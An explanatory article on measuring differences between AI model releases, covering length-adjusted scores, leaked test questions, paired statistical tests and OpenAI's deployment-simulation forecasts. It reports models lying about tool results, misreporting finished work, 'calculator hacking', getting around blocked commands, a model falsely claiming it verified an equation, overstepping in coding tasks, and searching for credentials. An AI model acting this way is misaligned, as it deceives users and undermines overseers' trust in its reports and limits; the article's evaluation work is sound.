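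But longer answers can be better when they add valuable information, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a longer reply earns a point by warning that two medicines interact, the correction takes away credit for something the patient needed to know. The raw score is a better measure of how much of the physicians' list a reply covers, and the adjusted score of how efficiently it does so.

The formula also assumes that every 500 characters add the same number of points. If the gains shrink as replies get longer, the formula penalizes GPT-5.1 too much. OpenAI also applied the length correction for HealthBench Professional to Claude models, which may gain more or less from extra length than OpenAI's own. The 2,000-character starting point matters less, because changing it would move every model's score by the same amount.

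The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much more sensitive to the penalty. Sol is 7.5 points behind on the raw score but only 0.7 behind after the correction, and raising the penalty from 2.99 to about 3.3 points would make them equal. A reader could call the change from GPT-5 to Sol a clear regression or almost no change, depending on how much they value brevity.

On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 before correction for length, compared with 51.0 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5.1's replies were about 1,250 characters longer. The length correction is therefore unlikely to be the only reason GPT-5.1 looks worse. Readers can make such checks when developers publish the raw score, adjusted score and average length together, as OpenAI does.

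### A mistake in the set-up

Even a developer testing its own model can get the settings wrong. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported an adjusted score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional. On September 22, 2026, it revised Astra's HealthBench figures in the system card to correct a "misconfiguration", which it didn't describe. The revision raised the score to 64.7 and widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.5, from 2.9 points to 4.2.

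Sol's figures in the Astra card match those from July, down to the average number of characters in its replies, so OpenAI evidently reused the July results instead of running Sol again. Reusing old results saves money, but a mistake in the new run then affects only one of the two models. If OpenAI had run both models with the same wrong setting, the scores might still have been wrong, but the difference between them would probably have been more accurate.

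### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorised answers. Such leaks tend to favour the newer release. A model that finished training in the summer of 2025 can't have learnt from questions published that November, but its successor might have.

The private questions in AA-Omniscience allow a check for leaks, because models that had memorised the public questions would score higher on them. When Artificial Analysis launched v1.1, it found that the net scores of 86 models were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. Widespread leakage is therefore unlikely. A leak affecting one model might not show in the average, so a tester comparing two releases should check the gap between public and private scores for each.

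Artificial Analysis also gave private tests more weight in its index in September 2026, saying this was to prevent gaming. But testing a model through its developer's API means sending the developer the questions. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its private test on those terms.

Another way to detect a leak is to write new questions. Dietz and colleagues recommend this for search tests, where a lower score on new topics suggests that a model had memorised the old ones. OpenAI built a second set for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, because models might have read about older flaws in training. The new set used flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on the new one, while Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

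The new set may be harder, so these falls don't prove that either model had memorised anything. But Astra was well ahead on both sets, so memorising older flaws is unlikely to explain its whole lead over Sol.

If an answer key repeats a common misconception, a less accurate release gets credit for repeating it, while a better one is marked wrong for answering correctly. Faulty grading rules can have the same effect. The banking test that Artificial Analysis updated in August had wrongly graded some runs in which the model recovered from a setback, so a new release that was better at recovering might have received too little credit for it.

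Known mistakes in an answer key can also help reveal a leak. If a model gives the key's wrong answers much more often than other models do, it has probably seen the key or learnt from the same faulty source.

### Steps for a like-for-like comparison

1. Record the exact model ID, test date, effort level and fallback setting for both releases. If either name is an alias, find out which snapshot it points to.
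2. Run both releases on the same questions during the same period, alternating between them, so that a fault in the provider's service is likely to affect both.
3. Use the same prompt, tools, harness and output limit. If the new release needs a different prompt, run both releases with both prompts and report all four results.
4. Count refusals separately and record which model wrote each answer. Report the results with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures.
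5. Save every answer and record its length.
6. Use one fixed version of the grader for all the answers, without telling it which release wrote them. Have people check a sample from each release.
7. When the questions or grader change, run or grade the old release again and publish both sets of scores for it.
8. Include some questions that nobody has published, and compare each release's results on them with its results on the public ones.

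### Reading a system card's table

A reader of a system card can't rerun the tests, but can look for signs that the columns aren't comparable.

- Check the change log for corrections, and note the date of any figure quoted elsewhere. News coverage of Astra's launch may still give its old HealthBench scores.
- Look up the older models in the previous card. Identical figures suggest that the developer reused old results, while different ones suggest a new snapshot, grader or set of questions.
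- Find out whether each score comes from the same effort level or from each model's best one.
- Check what counts as a failure. OpenAI's launch table gives Sol a rate of 0.29% on a test of getting around blocked commands, but the system card says 5%. The smaller figure appears to count only the cases in which Sol exploited a gap in the safeguard, while the larger one also includes repeated attempts at similar commands.
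- Read the footnotes on competitors' scores. For one computer-use test, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained with the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. For a design test in the same announcement, it used Claude scores that included three modifications described in Anthropic's system card.
- For tests of long answers, look for the average length and the score before any correction.

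## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Suppose a tester asks both releases the same 1,000 questions under the same conditions. The old release gets 120 wrong and the new one 100, so the measured error rate falls from 12% to 10%. A different set of questions, or a second run of the same ones, would have given slightly different numbers, so the tester has to work out whether chance alone could explain the gap of two percentage points.

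| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old release right | 850 | 30 |
| Old release wrong | 50 | 70 |

### Where chance comes in

The 1,000 questions are a sample of all the questions the tester could have asked. Another sample might happen to contain more questions that the old release answers correctly.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Even at temperature 0, which should make a model choose the same words every time, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. Tiny rounding errors in a model's arithmetic vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. These errors can change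 a word, which can alter the rest of the answer.

Graders also make mistakes. When Kaplan had his grader mark 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the noise in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from variation in the models' answers. But marking twice with one grader can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes both times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the choice among three graders contributed 44% of the variance on a safety test.

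These findings are compatible, because most of a grader's consistent leniency or harshness cancels out when it marks both releases.

### The standard error of a rate

The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For an error rate *p* on *n* unrelated questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

The standard error for the old release is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000), or 1.03 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 10% to 14%.

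This formula accounts for error from the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers, but not from the choice of grader or the wording of the prompt. In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included the grader and prompt wording. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval gets narrower while the error from the grader stays the same. Using three graders and three prompt wordings on the safety test would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

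### Related questions count for less

The formula also assumes that a model that gets one question right is no more or less likely to get the next one right. Many tests break this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question on it wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating each group of related questions as a cluster. To calculate the clustered standard error, the tester subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. The tester then adds the squares, divides by *n*², where *n* is the total number of questions, and takes the square root. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error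 grows.

On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 unrelated questions (9,622 ÷ 3.05²). The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies so much, testers need to calculate the correction for each test.

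Errors also cluster within long answers, so a tester who checks 7,000 claims from 1,000 answers should treat each answer as a cluster. For the same reason, Kaplan treated the six wordings of each of his 30 questions as one cluster.

### Comparing the releases question by question

The simplest way to compare two releases is to treat their scores as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.03² + 0.95²), or 1.40 points. Dividing the 2-point difference by this standard error gives a *z* of about 1.4. If the releases were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. Testers usually want that probability, the *p*-value, to be below 5%, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96.

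But the tester asked both releases the same questions, and can use that. On 920 of them the releases were both right or both wrong, which gives no information about which is better. On the other 80, the new release fixed 50 errors and made 30 new ones. If the releases were equally good, each of these 80 questions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √80, or 8.9. The actual gap is 20, so

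*z* = (50 − 30) ÷ √(50 + 30) = 2.2.

The *p*-value is now about 3%, and the improvement is probably real. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the size of the improvement is still very uncertain.

Pairing helps because the two releases get many of the same questions wrong. They share 70 errors on the 1,000 questions, whereas they would share only about 12 if their errors were unrelated. With 12 shared errors, the new release would have corrected 108 of the old release's errors and introduced 88 new ones, and *z* would be 20 ÷ √196, or 1.4, as before. Treating the scores as separate samples counts differences in question difficulty as noise, even though both releases answered the same questions.

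The method is based on a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They calculate that if a model has 50% accuracy and its altered version disagrees with it on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. A real regression could then be mistaken for chance. In one of their examples, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points, and the paired test gave a *p*-value below 0.00002.

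Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how large a difference must be to be significant on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, if the models solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer each | 11 points |
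| Paired, one answer each | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

Averaging repeated answers to each question works well because the noise from varying answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. It can't remove the second kind of noise, since a tester who asks 100 questions ten times each still has a sample of only 100 questions. Setting the temperature to 0 isn't a good substitute for averaging because it changes the model's behaviour. In an example Miller gives, it also triples the variance due to the choice of questions.

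Readers of a published table usually can't do a paired test, because they don't have the results for each question. Wang found that on many tests, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example, this rule of thumb gives about 1.0 points, and the true figure is 0.9.

The rule gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 0.65 points lower, which could easily be chance. Its error rate was almost 18 points lower, which is more than 20 standard errors even if we treat the scores as separate samples.

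### Questions that the new release breaks

The new release in the example is better on average, but it gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right. These errors, called negative flips, make up 3% of all the questions, or 3.4% of the 880 that the old release answered correctly. A customer whose product depends on those 30 answers will experience the update as a regression.

Some answers flip between right and wrong without any update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an unchanged model 40 hard maths and programming tasks twice and got the same result both times on only 31. A tester should therefore run the old release twice. If 15 right answers turn wrong on the second run, about half of the 30 that turned wrong after the update could be ordinary variation. The paired test remains valid because random flips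 occur in both directions.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate lasting changes from noise by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. He used small open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Update | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

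In both cases, the small average gain was the net result of much larger gains and losses. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

The exact shares of changed questions are doubtful. Cacioli used one threshold for every question in a pair of releases, and for Llama he counted a question as changed if it moved by at least two answers in ten. If both releases get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a change that large about half the time. He reports finding even more change when he allowed for difficulty, but his Llama totals also conflict, with 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another. Still, many of the changes are too large to be noise. Half of the Llama questions he flagged moved by at least five answers in ten, and chance would produce a change that large at most about 4% of the time.

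One researcher's results suggest that testing each question once is a poor way to find the ones that changed. Of the 329 Llama questions that flipped in a single run at temperature 0, 83 showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

### Predicting which answers will break

If a company could tell which answers an update was likely to break, it could have a person check them or send those requests to the old release. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign in six updates to open Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models released between 2023 and 2025, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six tests, two each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

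Across the five updates that were the study's main focus, the new model got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. The highest figure came from an update to Mistral, on a set of hard maths problems, even though average accuracy on that set rose by 1.8 points.

Sheng and Lu tried signals from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer and the gap between its first and second choices. They also compared the two models by measuring how far the update shifted the probabilities of the same words and the internal activity behind them. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a broken question as riskier than an unbroken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

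No signal was best in every setting. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked well, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger test. On harder maths and on programming, the shift in word probabilities often added useful information, because a model can write a faulty program very confidently. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Broken questions weren't simply those the old model had found hard, especially in programming.

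The good multiple-choice scores depend on the tester already knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, they fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, which aren't regressions. Another signal, the change in the probabilities of the answer options, scored close to 1, but this is trivial because if the old model chose the right option, any different choice must be wrong.

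Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, signals that compared the two models caught 27 to 31% of the negative flips. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly, so accuracy clearly improved in only one case, by 1.8 points on the small HumanEval test. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company should expect less. Most of the signals need access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

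Earlier research tried to train models in ways that prevent flips. Yan and colleagues did this for image recognition in 2021, and Xie and colleagues addressed the problem for language models the same year. MUSCLE, a 2024 method, trains a small add-on that makes a new model more compatible with the old one. According to Cacioli, it reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

### Checking the test against itself

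A tester can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. In this null test, the model answers every question twice, and the tester analyses the two sets of answers as if they came from different releases. The true difference is zero whatever the grader's biases, so a clear measured difference points to a fault in the test, such as a change in the provider's service between the two runs.

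One statistically significant result proves little, since 5% of tests should look significant by chance even when there is no real difference. Kaplan ran 40 such null tests on the questions he used to measure power-seeking, and two gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, as expected. His earlier work on faster ways of running models included a method that in theory leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. When its score differed from the original model's, the cause was a bug, and he found two this way.

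The null test can't detect a grader that favours the new release's style, because both sets of answers have the same style.

### The smallest change a test can detect

A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small. Testers should state the smallest real change they had a good chance of detecting. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% threshold, this is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). In the example, the standard error is 0.89 points, so the smallest such change is 2.5 points. A real improvement of 2 points would reach significance only about 60% of the time.

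IFBench has 300 prompts, so by the rule of thumb, a model scoring 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the test can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. Scores near the top of the scale vary less. Using the same 30 questions for both models, Kaplan could detect a change of 3.2 points in a model that passed about 95% of the time, but only a change of at least 10.8 points in one that passed about 63%.

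To claim that two releases perform equally well, a tester should decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. The releases count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in either direction. In the example this interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the releases count as equivalent if the margin is 4 points but not if it is 3.

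A difference can be real and still be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares 12 models' scores on 900 matched puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models did detectably better in one language, but by no more than 4.8 points, so all 12 counted as performing equivalently in both. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for most comparisons of releases, where the whole improvement is often smaller.

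### Failures too rare to appear in the test

If a failure has probability *p* on each trial, *n* independent trials will produce no failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test with no failures is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target in its hacking test. If that result came from 100 attempts, the true attack rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without an attack on that target. Repeating a few prompts thousands of times wouldn't be enough, because attempts at the same prompt aren't independent.

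Comparing two releases on rare failures is harder still. Suppose the old release fails on three of 1,000 prompts and the new one on none. If they were equally reliable, the chance that all three failures came from the same release would be 2 × (½)³, or 25%. The chance drops below 5% only at six failures against none. With so few disagreements, testers should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, because the formula for *z* gives 2.0 for four against none, which implies a probability below 5% when the exact figure is 12.5%.

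### Testing many categories at once

System cards often report dozens of categories. If a tester compares two equally good releases on 20 unrelated categories, the chance that at least one difference looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A reported decline in a single category may therefore be noise.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories would need a *p*-value below 0.25%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The 2-point improvement in the example has a *p*-value of about 3%, so it wouldn't be significant under either correction if that were the smallest of the 20 *p*-values.

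Averaging all the categories avoids this problem but can hide a real change. When Kaplan first tested a model trained on harmful medical advice, its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two seemed to have got worse. He wrote new questions for those two and tested again. The fall on the power-seeking questions shrank from about 18 points to 12 but was still clear. Categories that stand out in a first test often do so partly by chance, so a repeat with fresh questions gives a fairer estimate. Kübler and colleagues also offer three ways to combine several tests into one decision, for customers who only need to know whether a model has got worse overall.

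### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller's formula for sample size, at an 80% chance of detection and a 5% threshold, comes to

*n* = 7.85 × *V* ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the change to detect, as a fraction, and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a paired test, *V* is roughly the share of questions on which the releases disagree. Because *d* is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

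The numbers in the table are for unrelated questions, each answered once. The middle columns use error rates of about 11%, as in the example, and the last column uses the rule of thumb for a test on which models get half the questions wrong. Clustering as strong as DROP's would multiply the numbers by about nine, while averaging repeated answers would reduce them. For a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that asking each question ten times could lower the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

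| Change to detect | 11% errors, separate samples (questions per release) | 11% errors, paired, releases disagree on 8% | 50% errors, paired, releases disagree on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 610 | 250 | 780 |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 15,400 | 6,300 | 19,600 |

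## Forecasting error rates in use before a release

Before a release, a developer wants to know how often users will encounter each kind of failure. Most tests can't measure this, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, for example, use real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives GPT-5.4's failure rates both on these prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT use.

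| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies | Hard-prompt rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

A score on hard prompts shows how a model handles difficult cases, but the error rate in use also depends on how often users bring it such cases. No single multiplier therefore converts the error rate on hard prompts into the rate in use. Harassment looked three times as common as sexual content on the hard prompts, but it was rarer in use.

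Failure rates on hard prompts can also wrongly predict whether a new release will fail more or less often in use than the one it replaces. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published an alternative that it calls deployment simulation. It has five steps.

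1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard the reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
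5. After the release, use the same grader and instructions on replies that real users received, and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to find a hotel in Lisbon, then asked it to check the price. GPT-5.4 would receive both messages and GPT-5.2's first reply, and would write only the second. The simulation therefore can't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in a row in early experiments, but saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

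The forecasts were based on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (all in their "Thinking" versions). The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, API requests and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

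OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. Even "fabricated facts" covers only claims that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue, so giving a museum's old closing time in good faith wouldn't count. The paper points out that the method could measure any behaviour, but this study doesn't forecast how often users will meet an honest mistake.

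### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with hard prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, giving 27 cases. In 13 cases the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

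The gap is less conclusive than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could only predict no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7. A developer also doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot, and in the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8.

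Predicting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But because some behaviours are almost 90 times as common as others, a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

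A tougher baseline forecasts that the new model's rate will equal the old model's. The simulation was closer than this baseline to GPT-5.4's real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a test to settle the comparison, recording the method and their forecasts before seeing the results. The test scores each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the number of failures OpenAI later counted, then averages the scores across behaviours. On this measure, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.66). A few common behaviours heavily influence the average, so a large error on one of them can outweigh many small successes.

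Also, some of the forecasts behind that result were made after the release. The team registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set beat neither the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64) nor the hard prompts (*p* = 0.13). The second set did beat the hard prompts (*p* = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the team corrected mistakes in the figures it had compared the forecasts with. This weakened the result to *p* = 0.047, which the team doesn't treat as confirmation.

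The forecasts for dishonest behaviour are the most relevant to comparing releases. All the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
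| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. It forecast that concealed uncertainty would rise by 39%, but it barely changed.

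### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, when a user asks how much interest a loan will cost, the model might do the multiplication in the browser and present this step as a search. The answer may be right, but the user gets a false account of where it came from.

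This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and concluded that their automated search for new faults would have caught the behaviour in advance. It's the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations from that period, and it was fairly common, so we can't infer much from this one success about how often the search would miss something rarer.

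The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that the problem would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

Such an error can come from the replay environment, if the model's tools and settings differ from those in the real product, or from the conversations, because people may ask a new model for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Any difference between GPT-5.4's behavior in real use and in the replay of its own conversations is due to the environment, while any difference between its behavior in the two replays is due to the conversations.

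The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The two sources of error multiply, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast (21 ÷ 2.5). The team suspects that it generated the replays with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

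That is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The conversations still matter, though, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also changed its system prompts during those weeks, however. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

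OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail, is still needed to find rare but severe failures.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a simulation

Replayed conversations should make a model less likely to suspect a test, because everything before the last reply comes from a real exchange. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real use, simulated use and six groups of ordinary tests, including maths, coding and attempts to provoke deception.

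| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2, shown the whole exchange, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says someone is testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

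The first row measures whether GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. The model relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

The simulation is much closer to real use than the ordinary tests are on all three measures. This removes one common reason to distrust a test result, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate, since the calculator-hacking forecast failed for a different reason. Two of the three measures also depend on the model stating its suspicions in its written reasoning.

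### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It had both models replay conversations from GPT-5.5's time in service and compared the two simulations. Any flaw in the replay environment that affects both models equally cancels out.

OpenAI forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport finished work about 30% less often. It found no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misbehaviour. Fabricated facts seem to have become more common, but OpenAI gives little weight to this increase because fabrication is rare and the grader often flags it wrongly.

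OpenAI used a lenient statistical standard. It counted a change as significant if its *p*-value was below 0.1, twice the usual threshold, and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. It named four significant changes. The other two were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. If it tested about 20 behaviours, as in the June study, about two would count as significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

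The replay environment also introduced errors. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour and 1.2 for disallowed content. Some of the errors for dishonesty were too large to be due to chance. Comparing two simulations removes only the error that the models share. If the replay inflated GPT-5.5's rate of concealed uncertainty by 50% and Sol's by 35%, OpenAI would see a 10% improvement that didn't exist. With GPT-5.5's rate still inflated by 50%, the replay would have to inflate Sol's by only 5% to produce a false 30% improvement.

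The forecast about finished work is therefore moderate evidence that ChatGPT users would get fewer false reports from Sol. The forecast about uncertainty is weak evidence of any change, and the June study's forecast for the same behaviour had been wrong. Neither forecast covers how often Sol gets facts wrong, which OpenAI measured separately on conversations in which users had flagged errors.

A check against real use would be more useful than any of these calculations. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, and it promised to prioritize such checks. Two months later, in the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, it reported a new simulation of its staff's coding work but didn't revisit the ChatGPT forecasts for Sol.

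### Simulating coding work inside OpenAI

The replay of staff coding tasks in which Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 was also a deployment simulation. OpenAI grades actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of the problems OpenAI saw when its staff used Sol were cases of dishonesty. In one, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it hadn't.

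A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' results. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

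To test how realistic this set-up was, Williams and colleagues had a judging model pick the real ending of a session from a pair, one real and one simulated. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it. In the later simulations of Sol and Astra, the figure was about 42%, so the judging model could sometimes distinguish the two.

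In a rough check of the coding forecast for Sol, severity-3 actions rose by about the predicted amount when OpenAI's staff used the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Sol overstepped far more than GPT-5.5, which is true in relative terms, but severe cases were rare. In OpenAI's next simulation, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 740.

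OpenAI ran that simulation to compare Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

| Flags from the monitoring model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Reasoning shows evaluation awareness | 2.8% of tasks | 9.6% of tasks |

The fall from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks are treated as independent, *z* is at least 39 ÷ √107, or 3.8. Deception, concealed uncertainty and overstepping all decreased, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

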